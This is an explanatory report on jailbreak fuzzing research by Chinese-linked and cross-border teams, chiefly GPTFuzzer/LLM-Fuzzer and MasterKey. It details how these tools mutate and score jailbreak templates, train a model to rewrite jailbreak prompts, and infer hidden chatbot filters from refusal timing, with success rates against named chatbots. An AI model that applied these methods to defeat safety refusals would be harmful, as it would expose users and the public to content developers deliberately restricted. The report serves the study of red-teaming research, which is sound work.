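# Company security labs and cross-border teams in Chinese jailbreak fuzzing research

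## Jailbreak fuzzing and the organisations behind it

Jailbreak fuzzing is an automated method of finding prompts that make a large language model answer requests it should refuse. It adapts fuzzing, a software-testing technique in which one program feeds another many unexpected inputs and records the ones that cause a failure. Since 2023, much of the published research has come from teams that combine researchers from Chinese technology companies, mainland Chinese universities, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and universities in the United States and Australia. Other groups also build jailbreak fuzzers. *TurboFuzzLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025), for example, has five authors who all work at Amazon Web Services. A paper from one of the Chinese-linked teams, by contrast, can have authors with different employers in several countries, which makes it hard to tell how the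 team chose the models it attacked or how its findings moved between university and company.

### The fuzzing loop

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content its developer trained or filtered it to refuse. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) formalise this in *SoK*, a survey mostly by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. An attacker applies a transformation T to a harmful prompt P, and the model M replies with M(T(P)). A judge, which may be a person or another model, then decides whether the reply fulfils the intent of P. The judge compares the reply with P because T may disguise the request too well for a comparison with T(P) to be meaningful.

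A jailbreak template is reusable text with a slot for any forbidden question. Fuzzers mostly search for templates because a good one works for many questions and sometimes for many models.

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word "fuzz" to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used it for a program that sent streams of random characters to other programs. Later fuzzers became more selective. They make new inputs from a pool of existing ones, called seeds, and many add inputs that produce interesting behaviour to the pool. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a free tool from 2013, made this approach popular. It was also the model for *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a paper that grew partly out of an internship at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group.

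Their loop starts by choosing a seed, here a template that people have already written and shared online. The fuzzer can pick seeds at random, take them in turn, or score them. A common score is r̄ + c√(2 ln N / (n + 1)), where r̄ is the seed's average success so far, N is the number of rounds, n is the number of times the fuzzer has picked that seed, and c is a constant. The first term raises the score of templates that have worked, and the second raises the score of those rarely picked. Yu and colleagues found that a search guided by this score could still keep picking descendants of one early success, so they arranged the templates in a family tree, reduced the reward for long lines of descent, and let the fuzzer sometimes return to an older template.

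Next, a second language model alters the seed template, because the bit flips and byte shuffles that software fuzzers can use would turn English into gibberish. This model lengthens, shortens or rephrases the template, merges it with another, or writes a new one in a similar style. The fuzzer then puts a forbidden question into the gap, sends the result to the target model and passes the reply to the judge. It adds templates that worked to the pool, discards the rest, and repeats the process until the query budget runs out.

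Judging whether an attempt succeeded is harder in jailbreak fuzzing than in software fuzzing, where a crash is unmistakable. Yu and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if the chatbot played the role the template assigned but declined the question, and as a jailbreak if it gave a stern warning but then answered. Other teams have changed other parts of the fuzzing loop. *PAPILLON* (2024), for instance, is a fuzzer that starts with an empty seed pool and uses a two-level judge.

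This was a short step for a software-security researcher. Manès and colleagues define fuzz testing as a check on whether a program violates a security policy, which can be any rule whose violation is visible from outside. The first such policy was that a program should not crash, and another is that a chatbot should not answer a particular question. They also note that outsiders are more likely to use fuzzers than ordinary testing tools, which often assume access to source code. An academic testing a commercial chatbot is such an outsider. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference, lists the steps of software fuzzing and then nearly the same steps for language models. It identifies mutation as the step that cannot be carried over.

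The same people could work on both software fuzzing and attacks on AI models. The publications page (*论文发表*) of the System Software and Security Laboratory (系统软件与安全实验室) at Fudan University in Shanghai lists a fuzzer for automated parking systems next to an attack on models that handle both images and text.

Fuzzing is still a small branch of jailbreak research. Xu and colleagues list 34 representative attacks and classify only one, GPTFuzzer, as template-based. Most of the others use signals from inside the model, human-designed persuasion strategies, or a language model that generates prompts from scratch.

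### Three kinds of access

A fuzzer works by trial and error, so what it can attack depends on how many trials the target's owner allows. Yu and colleagues gave their fuzzer up to 500 queries for a single resistant question. To find templates that worked across 100 questions, they needed 100 queries to test each candidate, so a limit of 50,000 queries allowed 500 candidates. Another search, across three models at once, used 80,000 queries.

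Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the easiest targets for jailbreak fuzzing. A team can run them on its own machines without per-query fees or the risk of account suspension, and the model stays the same from month to month. The team must supply the hardware, however. Yu and colleagues used a server with eight Nvidia A100 processors, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. Having the weights also allows white-box attacks, which exploit the model's internal calculations, but a fuzzer needs only black-box access, the ability to send prompts and read replies.

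A paid programming interface, or API, gives black-box access to a model on the developer's servers. Software can send queries automatically, but the developer charges for them, limits their rate and can monitor them. Yu and colleagues used over 300 million tokens (word fragments, the unit of billing) querying ChatGPT, and they warn that a fuzzer that sends queries too often risks being blocked. The developer can also change the model. Yu and colleagues show a template that worked on one version of ChatGPT but failed on the next until they added new text to the beginning.

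In 2023, Yu and colleagues could reach Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's Bard and PaLM 2 only through web pages meant for human visitors. They ran no search on these models, only a transfer test, which tries prompts found on one model against another that played no part in the search. With five finished templates and 100 questions, the test took at most 500 prompts per model. Sending 80,000 queries through a web page would have been impractical, but the lack of an API doesn't fully explain the choice, because they had API access to GPT-4 and still ran only a transfer test on it.

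The amount of testing researchers can do also depends on how many jailbreak attempts a provider tolerates. *MasterKey* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a study led from Nanyang, trained a language model to write jailbreak prompts. Its main evaluation used 272,000 queries, all to American services. The Chinese company Baidu suspended accounts on its chatbot, Ernie, after repeated failed attempts, so the team used only 20 prompts and 20 questions there.

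### What companies and universities bring

The most important companies here are Ant Group, Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, and the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. Ant's security researchers were already accomplished at fuzzing ordinary software. According to Ant's own account, which BestHub reposted as *Zhejiang University and Ant Group Joint Paper Wins ACM CCS 2021 Best*, a team from Zhejiang University and Ant's Light Year Lab won a best-paper award at a leading security conference for a fuzzer that tests hypervisors, the software that lets one computer run several virtual ones. The paper's second author, Xingwei Lin, was also second author of *GPTFUZZER* two years later. AntTech's *2023 Security and Trustworthy Computing Research Summary* lists fourteen security papers by Ant and its academic partners at top venues, including one on fuzzing the core of Apple's macOS.

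A company can pay salaries, take interns, buy computing power and choose the research questions. If it trains its own models, it can also test them without asking anyone for an account. In 2022 Ant began a funding programme for security students. BestHub's *Ant Group Launches Cybersecurity Student Innovation Funding Program to Foster Industry‑Academia Collaboration* describes, again in Ant's words, how the company offered topics tied to its own systems and how its mentors guided the students and graded their interim results. None of the topics named there is jailbreaking, but the programme shows one way a company's priorities can reach a student's research. Ant has continued to work with universities. In 2026 the newsletter AI Safety in China reported a joint framework from Tsinghua University and Ant for securing OpenClaw, which is AI agent software.

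Joint papers by companies and universities are routine in China. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted papers at leading AI conferences and found far more joint papers from China than from any other country. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and Alibaba published the most, with Alibaba ahead in 2019 and 2021. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) cites a paper on hidden triggers in AI agents by researchers at Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI. A company author on a jailbreak paper is therefore weak evidence that the company has a special interest in the subject.

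Universities supply the doctoral students who do most of the work and the professors who supervise them. University researchers also know how to get the work published. One of the four security conferences that Manès and colleagues searched for fuzzing papers was USENIX Security, where the GPTFuzzer team later presented. Researchers with a record in software fuzzing were therefore submitting to reviewers they already knew.

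The Nanyang group collaborated especially widely. *MasterKey* lists five authors from Nanyang, two from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, one from the University of New South Wales in Australia and one from Virginia Tech in the United States. Three authors at Northwestern University, near Chicago, worked with one from Ant. Mainland laboratories such as Fudan's contribute their own testing resources, including a set of safety questions based on China's national standard.

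### Which work counts as Chinese

"Chinese" here covers papers with at least one author at a company or university in mainland China, along with closely connected work by the same cross-border teams. The term refers to institutions, not anyone's nationality. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a similar method on its *AI safety* page, which credits an organisation with any article that has at least one author from that organisation. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that 12% of AI safety articles have Chinese-affiliated authors, compared with 30% for American organisations. Both counts miss authors whose affiliation is absent from the data and exclude articles published only in Chinese.

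Counting a paper as Chinese if it has at least one author at a Chinese institution is generous. *GPTFUZZER* qualifies with one such author in four and *MasterKey* with two in nine, though most of the *GPTFUZZER* team came from an American university and most of the *MasterKey* team from a Singaporean one. Concordia AI uses a stricter test to identify China's main safety research groups. It looks at the last two or three names on each paper, on the assumption that the senior researchers who guided the work come last. Neither paper has a senior author at a Chinese institution if the test uses the last two names, but both do if it uses the last three.

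Concordia AI counts a team at ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, among the key Chinese groups, even though the researchers who did the relevant work were in the United States.

These mixed cases are common across AI research. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) counts a paper as an international collaboration for China when its authors' institutions are in China and at least one other country, and finds that China now rivals the United States and Europe by that measure. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that partnerships between China and the United States make up the largest share of cross-border co-authorship, about 12%, with Singapore, Australia and Hong Kong also deeply involved. A label like "Chinese jailbreak research" is therefore useful for finding papers but does not reliably show who led the work.

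### Reading a collaboration from a paper

Outsiders seldom see contracts or internal emails, so they learn about these partnerships mostly from the papers. The listed affiliations are the firmest evidence, since they show which institutions the authors were willing to name, but they can be incomplete. The first author of Ant's prize-winning hypervisor paper was a doctoral candidate at Zhejiang University while also working at Ant. Jiahao Yu, the first author of *GPTFUZZER*, lists only Northwestern, and only a footnote shows that Yu did part of the work as an intern at Ant. The footnote establishes a working relationship with the company during the project, but not which part of the research Yu did there or whether the idea came from Ant or Northwestern.

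The 2023 version of *MasterKey* has no acknowledgements, where papers usually list grants and gifts, so its funding is unknown from that text. The equipment descriptions are little help, because both teams mention a server with eight A100 processors but neither identifies its owner.

In their ethics statement, Yu and colleagues write that before publication they informed the organisations behind the closed models they had tested. They do not mention informing the makers of the open-weight models. Deng and colleagues write in theirs that they reported their results to the chatbots' developers and were working with them on defences. Neither statement includes a date, a named recipient or a reply, so both are only the researchers' own accounts and need confirmation from the recipients.

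Teams do not always explain why they chose their target models. Deng and colleagues are unusually open about their reasons. They chose GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bing Chat and Bard because they were popular, diverse and accessible to researchers. They left Ernie out of their initial study because few Chinese jailbreak prompts existed and because of the suspended accounts. These reasons are practical and fit the limits on access, but Deng and colleagues do not say which of the paper's nine authors, from four universities, made the choice.

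## 2023: the Nanyang Technological University group and MasterKey

In May 2023 a team centred on Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore published a study of the jailbreak prompts that ChatGPT users were sharing online. Two months later most of the same people released MasterKey, a system that trains a language model to write jailbreak prompts for other models. The group expanded its testing from one company's models to chatbots from four companies, but it tested the only Chinese one, Baidu's Ernie, on a far smaller scale.

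### The ChatGPT study

For *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) went through the prompts posted on Jailbreak Chat from 11 February 2023 and had kept 78 of them by 27 April. The website collected prompts for getting around ChatGPT's restrictions. They put their collection online, and the GPTFuzzer team later used it as a source of seeds. Seven of the ten authors listed Nanyang as their institution. The other three were at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Australia, Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, and Virginia Tech in the United States.

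Three of the authors sorted the prompts separately, compared their labels and revised the categories until they agreed. They settled on ten patterns in three broad types, and one prompt could belong to several. About 97% of the prompts set up a pretence, 18% tried to make the model drop its restrictions altogether, and 6% disguised the request as a different task.

The team picked eight forbidden topics from OpenAI's usage policy and wrote five questions on each. It combined all 40 questions with all 78 prompts and sent each combination five times to GPT-3.5 and five times to GPT-4, the two models behind ChatGPT, for a total of 31,200 queries. The queries cost $402.21, a little over one cent each. Because the team judged the replies by hand, the time needed to read them probably limited the study more than the price of access.

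The counts in the study's tables give a success rate of 87.2% on GPT-3.5 and 74.6% on GPT-4. The running text lists 87.2% as the GPT-4 rate, apparently by mistake. Both rates overstate what the prompts achieved, because ChatGPT answered every question about political campaigning and high-risk government decisions with or without a jailbreak prompt, although OpenAI's policy prohibited both uses. Without those two topics, the GPT-4 rate falls to 66%, compared with 5% when the team asked the same questions directly.

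Liu and colleagues also followed one popular family of prompts through several versions. A version from late February worked in 93 of 200 attempts, and one from 6 March worked in all 200. They attribute the difference to OpenAI learning to block the older wording while users kept revising it, a manual process that fuzzers automate.

Liu and colleagues give no single reason for testing only ChatGPT, but their materials largely limited them to it. The prompts came from a site devoted to ChatGPT and the questions from OpenAI's policy. In a pilot test, they also tried two sizes of LLaMA, Meta's open-weight model, but every attempt succeeded because LLaMA had no mechanism for refusing. Researchers can't measure jailbreaks on a model that never refuses, so in early 2023 free access to a model's weights was less useful for jailbreak research than paid access to a model with safeguards.

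For future research, the team proposed matching jailbreaks to the vulnerability categories used in software security. It also suggested breaking prompts into components and applying "mutation operators", a term from software testing, to produce new variants. Such mutation is the central step of a jailbreak fuzzer, but the group's next project used a different approach.

The study's later publication shows that a label based on author order can change between versions of the same paper. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a 2024 workshop version with nine authors, titled *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*. Yang Liu, the Nanyang professor listed last in 2023, is not among them, so Kailong Wang of Huazhong is last. If Concordia AI's test for Chinese research groups covers the last two names on a paper, the workshop version passes and the original does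 not.

### How MasterKey's team chose its targets

Seven of MasterKey's nine authors had worked on the ChatGPT study, and the same four universities took part. The team presented the work in San Diego in February 2024 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), a leading security conference. In their slides, Deng and colleagues criticize earlier studies for dealing mainly with ChatGPT and relying on prompts that people had designed by intuition. They wanted an automatic generator that would work on many chatbots, to compare the safety of different systems and to check whether a model complies with regulations.

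The team began by comparing the usage policies of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Baidu. It chose these companies because each had a detailed policy, offered its chatbot to the general public and said that the chatbot used its own model. The team then wrote questions in ten prohibited categories and put them to each chatbot without any jailbreak prompt. Only Baidu's policy forbade content harmful to national security and unity. Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, also refused questions about political campaigning, which its written policy did not mention, while OpenAI's models answered them despite a written ban.

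For the jailbreak experiments, Deng and colleagues kept only the four categories that all the providers restricted: illegal activity, harmful content, violations of privacy and adult content. This made the chatbots comparable but removed the topics on which a Chinese chatbot differed most from its American competitors, so the experiments could not show whether Ernie's political restrictions were easier or harder to bypass than its other restrictions.

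The team then tried 85 existing prompts, taken from websites and earlier research, some of it the team's own, on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard. Most targeted ChatGPT, so the team replaced that name with the name of the chatbot it was testing. The prompts succeeded in 21.12% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 7.13% on GPT-4, but in only 0.40% on Bard and 0.63% on Bing Chat.

The rates for OpenAI's models are far below those of the May study. OpenAI had probably blocked many of the published prompts in the meantime. Stricter judging of the replies could also have contributed, since people judged them in both studies. Dropping the unrestricted topics doesn't explain the fall, because the May counts for the same four categories work out at 83% for GPT-3.5 and 64% for GPT-4. A success rate from 2023 describes a model in a particular month and is a poor guide to the same product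 a few months later.

Deng and colleagues gave three reasons for choosing their four main targets. Popularity is the most straightforward, because a weakness in a widely used chatbot affects more people. Diversity is a weaker reason, because the selection covered only two developers' models. Three of the four targets ran on OpenAI models, including Bing Chat, which Microsoft had built on GPT-4, according to a news report that the team cites. Those three did differ in the filters and instructions around the model, which matter for jailbreaking.

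The chatbots' accessibility to researchers is harder to determine. The GPTFuzzer team, which had only web access to Bard, ran no search on it. MasterKey's query totals imply 68,000 queries to Bard in the main evaluation alone, so the lack of an official API did not by itself prevent large-scale testing. Google and Microsoft evidently tolerated thousands of failed attempts, at least long enough for the MasterKey team to finish its experiments, but Baidu did not.

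### How MasterKey worked and what it achieved

The MasterKey team first measured how long Bard and Bing Chat took to refuse, and used the delays to infer how their hidden filters worked, an idea borrowed from attacks on web databases. It then trained Vicuna, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, to rewrite existing jailbreak prompts, and rewarded the rewrites that worked on the most chatbots and questions.

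MasterKey used its successes to train the model that writes the prompts, whereas a fuzzer uses each success to decide what to try next. But like GPTFuzzer, MasterKey started from prompts that people had shared online.

The team compared MasterKey with three other generators: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna without the special training. Each generator wrote ten variants of each of the 85 original prompts. The following success rates, in per cent, are averages over the four categories of forbidden questions, calculated from Deng and colleagues' reported results.

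| Chatbot attacked | Existing prompts | Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | Rewritten by GPT-4 | Rewritten by Vicuna | Rewritten by MasterKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.1 | 23.6 | 32.7 | 2.7 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 2.2 | 14.5 |
| Bard | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| Bing Chat | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 13.6 |
| Average | 7.3 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 1.4 | 21.6 |

MasterKey's prompts succeeded in 21.58% of attempts on average, against 7.33% for existing prompts. GPT-3.5 raises that average considerably, and the average for the other three chatbots is about 14%. The change is more striking on Bard and Bing Chat, where existing prompts almost never worked and MasterKey's succeeded in 14.51% and 13.63% of attempts. Deng and colleagues describe these as the first disclosed jailbreaks of the two services. MasterKey roughly doubled the success rate on OpenAI's models, which had already attracted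 most of the attention from researchers and hobbyists.

The untrained Vicuna's rewrites did worse than the original prompts. It sometimes repeated part of a prompt instead of rewriting all of it as asked. Since MasterKey is the same model after training, the training must account for nearly all of its advantage. This made the method easier for other university groups to reproduce, because they could download Vicuna too, but they would still have needed the hardware to train it and enough access to commercial chatbots to find out which rewrites worked.

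A second measure in the paper is less reliable. Deng and colleagues report that an average of 26.05% of MasterKey's prompts succeeded at least once across GPT-3.5 (38.2%), GPT-4 (42.3%), Bard (11.2%) and Bing Chat (12.5%). On three of these chatbots, the share of prompts that ever worked is lower than the share of queries that worked. This is impossible if every prompt was tested with the same questions, so the team must have calculated at least one of the measures differently from its stated definition.

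### The small test on Ernie

The main evaluation and the Ernie test differ enormously in size. The main evaluation breaks down as follows:

85 prompts × 10 variants × 20 questions × 4 generators × 4 chatbots = 272,000 queries

For Ernie, the team sampled 20 of the generated prompts, translated them and the 20 questions into simplified Chinese, and paired each prompt with each question. This produced 400 pairs, compared with 68,000 queries for each American chatbot. Deng and colleagues attribute the smaller test to Ernie's rate limit and the risk of suspension. Ernie also capped inputs at 600 tokens, which would have excluded some longer prompts.

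The prompts succeeded 6.45% of the time. Since 6.45% of 400 pairs is not a whole number, the team probably ran each pair five times, as it generally did. A rate of 6.45% would then mean exactly 129 successes in 2,000 attempts.

Ernie's rate is less than half of Bing Chat's, but this does not show that Ernie was safer. Translation might have weakened the prompts, a risk the team had given as one reason for leaving Ernie out of its earlier tests. Twenty prompts is also a small sample for a method in which, as Deng and colleagues observe, a few strong prompts produce much of the success. The team also did not try the original prompts on Ernie, so the test cannot show whether MasterKey's training helped there. It does show that some prompts developed on American chatbots still worked on a Chinese one after translation.

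Ernie, the Chinese product, received only 20 prompts, but the paper's introduction describes a comprehensive evaluation of five chatbots, including Ernie, with 850 generated prompts. On MasterKey's project page, Deng and colleagues also include Ernie in a "comprehensive evaluation across mainstream chatbots". A reader who saw only these summaries could easily conclude that the team had tested Chinese and American products equally.

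### What the university told the public

In a news release on 28 December 2023, NTU (2023) announced that MasterKey's prompts were "three times more effective than prompts generated by LLMs". The paper's main comparison gives a similar ratio of 2.9 (21.58% against 7.33%), but the lower figure is for existing prompts, most of which people had written and shared online, rather than for prompts generated by other LLMs.

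The release may still be right, since MasterKey was also three times as effective as the average of the three other generators, which was 7.2%. But the untrained Vicuna lowers that average considerably. MasterKey was almost 16 times as effective as Vicuna and less than twice as effective as GPT-4, the strongest of the three. "Three times" therefore fairly describes MasterKey's improvement over the prompts already in circulation but overstates its advantage over the best general-purpose model of the time.

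NTU's release also makes the project look more local than it was. It attributes the work to NTU's computer scientists and quotes three of them, but does not name the Australian, Chinese or American universities whose researchers co-wrote the paper. It lists ChatGPT, Bard and Bing Chat as the compromised systems and omits Ernie. It also states that Yang Liu led the study, which the author list cannot show. That statement supports the view of MasterKey as a Singaporean project with partners in other countries, although a university has an obvious reason to emphasise its own staff.

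NTU also said in the release that a model like MasterKey could keep creating new prompts after developers had patched their chatbots. Deng and colleagues tested several chatbots with different defences, but they did not test any chatbot before and after a patch.

### The authors' earlier work and company ties

Yang Liu had been publishing on fuzzing for years and had applied it to AI systems four years before MasterKey. His NTU page lists Skyfire (2017), which generates seeds for fuzzers, several later fuzzers for ordinary software, and DeepHunter (2019), a fuzzer for deep neural networks. The page also names him as programme director of a laboratory that NTU ran with the American computer maker HP.

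In 2016 Liu Yang spun off an NTU cybersecurity research programme and co-founded Scantist, which works on the reliability of open-source software, according to a feature on the website of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. SCAI's *LIU Yang* (2025), a biography for the Singapore Conference on AI, adds that he heads NTU's Cyber Security Research Centre and a national programme office for cybersecurity research, and that much of his research has reached the market. Neither page connects Scantist or Huawei with the jailbreak papers, but they show that moving research into companies was normal for him well before he worked on language models.

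The group's links with mainland China were largely through its students and staff. NTU's *Current Students and Staffs* lists people supervised by Tianwei Zhang, another Nanyang professor on both papers. All 13 visiting doctoral students listed, past and present, came from mainland Chinese universities. Four former research fellows now work at mainland universities, and two former doctoral students work at Huawei. With these connections, a paper with co-authors in Wuhan needed no special arrangement between institutions.

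The collaboration gained its Australian link when one of its members changed jobs. Both papers list Yuekang Li at UNSW, but Li dates his move there to August 2023, after the first versions of both papers had appeared. He had spent more than ten years at Nanyang, starting with his first degree. UNSW's *CSE welcomes Dr Yuekang Li* (2023) confirms that his last post there was in a laboratory that NTU shared with Continental, a German maker of car parts.

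Li's role was also larger than his place as the third of nine authors suggests, because he was MasterKey's corresponding author, the person who handles questions about a paper. Fuzzing was already his speciality, and according to UNSW he now leads a project on explainable fuzz testing with a grant from the Australian Research Council. His post at Continental is poor evidence that the company influenced the research, because its name appears on neither jailbreak paper and its car parts business has little to do with chatbots.

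Yi Liu, joint first author of both papers with Gelei Deng, had the closest ties to Chinese technology companies. On his website, Liu lists three months as a web developer at Baidu in 2018 and a year as an intern at Tencent from July 2019, where he analysed crashes in the small programs that run inside WeChat. He had also won several software-testing competitions. The Baidu internship ended more than four years before the Ernie test and seems to have given the team no special access, since they had trouble with suspended accounts.

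From May to September 2023, when both papers first appeared, he was an intern at the University of Alberta in Canada, where he worked on testing language models. Neither paper mentions that university. After finishing his doctorate in 2024, he joined Quantstamp, a company that checks blockchain software for security flaws, and in 2026 he became a lecturer at Griffith University in Australia. He supervises students at Griffith, UNSW, Huazhong and Zhejiang University, so he still works across borders, as he did on the 2023 papers.

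Deng came from penetration testing, which means attacking systems with their owners' permission to find weaknesses. According to his 2024 CV, he did this for Singaporean government agencies before starting a doctorate at Nanyang in 2020. As a student he worked on robot security and, with Yi Liu, on finding flaws in the interfaces through which web programs communicate. MasterKey's timing method, which borrows from database attacks, fits this background better than it fits conventional AI research.

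Deng had also worked since October 2022 for Quantstamp, a company that audited blockchain projects. He held this job throughout the research, but both 2023 papers give only Nanyang as his institution. His CV does not connect Quantstamp with MasterKey. It also lists work at Nanyang with Huawei and other industrial partners to check the security and stability of systems, but does not link this work to jailbreaking.

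Deng later formed ties with the companies whose models he had attacked. In January 2024, a month before the NDSS talk, he became a contractor in OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, a group of outside specialists who look for dangerous behaviour in the company's models. He lists GPT-4o, the image generator DALL-E 3 and the web-browsing agent Operator among the systems he helped to evaluate. Anthropic has also paid him through its reward programme for reporting flaws, according to the *Research Team* page of PentestGPT, an open-source penetration-testing tool that he and Yi Liu helped to build. Yi Liu reports receiving access to an OpenAI tool for detecting DALL-E images in 2024 and two such rewards from Anthropic in 2025.

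Neither man writes that the jailbreak papers led to these opportunities, although the timing makes a connection plausible. As a contractor, Deng could test models that OpenAI had not yet released, whereas the MasterKey team had worked on chatbots open to the public.

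## 2023 to 2024: an Ant Group internship and GPTFuzzer

GPTFuzzer grew out of an internship at Ant Group in Hangzhou, where Jiahao Yu, a doctoral student at Northwestern University, worked from June to August 2023. The preprint appeared in September. The team reran and expanded the study for the USENIX Security conference in August 2024, renaming the tool LLM-Fuzzer. Ant supported the work and employed one of the authors, but neither version of the study tests an Ant model. The team did most of its testing on models it could query cheaply and in bulk.

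### The summer at Ant

Yu's CV describes the internship as work on automatic red-teaming of large language models (attacking them to find weaknesses) and lists Xingwei Lin as his adviser. GPTFuzzer was therefore Yu's internship project, and Lin, the paper's second author, was supervising Yu, its first. It is unclear from the CV who proposed the topic. Several web pages in the paper's bibliography are listed as accessed on 8 August 2023, when Yu was still at Ant.

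Lin knew fuzzing well. His Black Hat speaker biography, *Xingwei Lin*, for a May 2021 security conference places him in Ant's Light-Year Lab and lists his research areas as fuzzing, virtualisation, and macOS and Windows security. According to BestHub, Ant set up the lab at the end of 2016 to study the security of basic software and devices, and the lab also helps protect Ant's financial systems. The lab's prize-winning hypervisor fuzzer found 35 vulnerabilities in small-scale tests, 17 of which received entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws. *V-Shuttle* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes that fuzzer, which was built on AFL, the tool that later inspired GPTFuzzer.

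The staffing was similar too. Gaoning Pan, the doctoral student who was first author of the hypervisor paper, was a research intern in the lab, according to InfoconDB's listing for the conference talk *Scavenger*. Pan and Lin held the same positions in that paper's author list as Yu and Lin did in GPTFuzzer's two years later. The GPTFuzzer papers list Lin's employer only as Ant Group, so he may have changed teams by 2023.

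Yu came from a different area. The two earlier papers listed on his website, *Jiahao Yu's Page*, explain the decisions of programs that learn by trial and reward. In a previous internship at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, he worked on deceiving a malware detector. So the fuzzing expertise probably came mainly from Lin, while Yu's background suited the part of the tool that uses past rewards to choose the next template.

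Yu and colleagues do not say who did what, but they report that four researchers, all authors, spent about three days labelling 7,700 chatbot replies by hand. The conference paper has exactly four authors, so Lin must have been one of the labellers, and Ant contributed hands-on work as well as money and supervision.

In the conference paper's acknowledgements, Yu and colleagues credit the Ant Group Research Intern Program and name no other funder. In one version of the preprint, they write that the project would not have been possible without Ant's "generous support", but they give no amount and do not explain whether the support covered a salary, computing or query fees. Three of the four authors worked at an American university, so a count of affiliations alone would not show that the only funder they name is a Chinese company.

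One version of the preprint, probably an early one, has three authors. Two of them have an Ant affiliation, including Jiahao Yu, who is also listed under Northwestern. The conference paper adds Zheng Yu of Northwestern, and only one of its four authors has an Ant affiliation.

Ant hosted the early work, but Yu was back at his university by the time the team ran the final experiments, which produced the published conference results. Those experiments used a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 and Google's open-weight Gemma models, also from 2024.

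### Starting templates from Singapore

The team took its 77 seed templates from the Nanyang-led study of May 2023, which came out weeks before Yu's internship began. The team wanted templates that would accept any question and work in a single message, so it excluded a type that splits the question into pieces and rewrote templates that relied on a longer conversation.

The two papers share no authors, and neither team mentions contact with the other. The Nanyang group's work reached a company-sponsored project almost immediately through the online collection.

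Yu and colleagues started from the Nanyang team's templates and also used them to train their judge, a small language model called RoBERTa, to recognise jailbreaks. They sent all 77 templates to ChatGPT with 100 questions each, then used the 7,700 labelled replies to train and check the judge.

Some of the forbidden questions came from Nanyang as well. The preprint uses 100 questions, 14 from one public dataset and 86 from another. The 86 must have come from a collection of conversations published by Anthropic, because the Nanyang study had only 40 questions, although the order in which the preprint cites the datasets suggests the reverse.

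One experiment in the preprint shows how much the choice of seeds mattered. The human-written templates had got Llama-2-7B, Meta's open-weight model, to answer 54 of the 100 questions. The team ran the fuzzer on the other 46, with a limit of 500 queries per question, and varied the seed templates.

| Starting templates | Questions unlocked (of 46) | Average queries per question |
|---|---|---|
| The five most successful | 46 | 22 |
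| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 | 106 |
| All 77 | 43 | 178 |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 | 359 |

The fuzzer needed 16 times as many queries with the worst set as with the best, so much of its efficiency depended on the hobbyists who wrote the prompts and the Nanyang team that gathered them. But the bottom row is also good evidence for the fuzzer, which got answers to nearly half of the remaining questions starting from templates that had failed on all 100.

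The templates became less effective while the team was working. An average of 52 of the 77 templates worked for each question on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, compared with 22 on the June version. Both versions could still be made to answer all 100 questions, so the preprint had no hard cases for GPT-3.5 like the 46 for Llama-2.

### The conference experiments

For the conference paper, the team built a harder test by sampling questions until it had 100 for which none of the 77 starting templates could jailbreak either Llama-2-7B or the newer GPT-3.5. The starting templates therefore score zero by design, so every success comes from a template that the fuzzer wrote.

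In the first experiment, the fuzzer worked on one question at a time and stopped at its first success or after 500 queries. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment five times and report these averages:

| Target | Questions unlocked (of 100) | Queries per question | Estimated cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 96.85 | 225 | $0.048 |
| Llama-2-7B | 90.00 | 345 | $0.062 |

The results varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of less than two questions for each model. The figure of 96.85 cannot be exactly right, because five whole numbers cannot have that average, but an error this small does not affect the conclusion.

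The comparison with the starting templates is uneven. All 77 templates had failed on each question, but the fuzzer could make 500 attempts. Some of its success may come from making more attempts, because a chatbot can refuse a prompt once and answer a similar one later.

Yu and colleagues also list errors by the judge as a limitation. In validation, RoBERTa's labels matched the human labels 96% of the time, but it wrongly marked 2.71% of harmless replies as jailbreaks. A single false alarm can end a search that stops at the first apparent success, and at that error rate one would occur after about 37 queries on average. The actual searches lasted far longer, so false alarms must have been much rarer here, probably because most replies were plain refusals. Some of the 97 and 90 successes could still be mistakes.

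In the second experiment, the fuzzer searched for general templates by trying each new one on all 100 questions, with a budget of 50,000 queries. The best single template jailbroke GPT-3.5 on 89% of the questions and Llama-2-7B on 58%. The best five together raised those figures to 93% and 85%.

The team calculated the reduced reward for long lines of descent as follows:

adjusted reward = max(r − 0.1 × L, 0.2)

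Here r is the share of questions on which the new template worked, and L is the length of the path through the family tree to its parent. A template that worked on 90 of 100 questions with a path length of 4 would score 0.5 instead of 0.9. A template that worked on only one of the 100 would score the minimum of 0.2 instead of 0.01, which gives weak new templates a chance.

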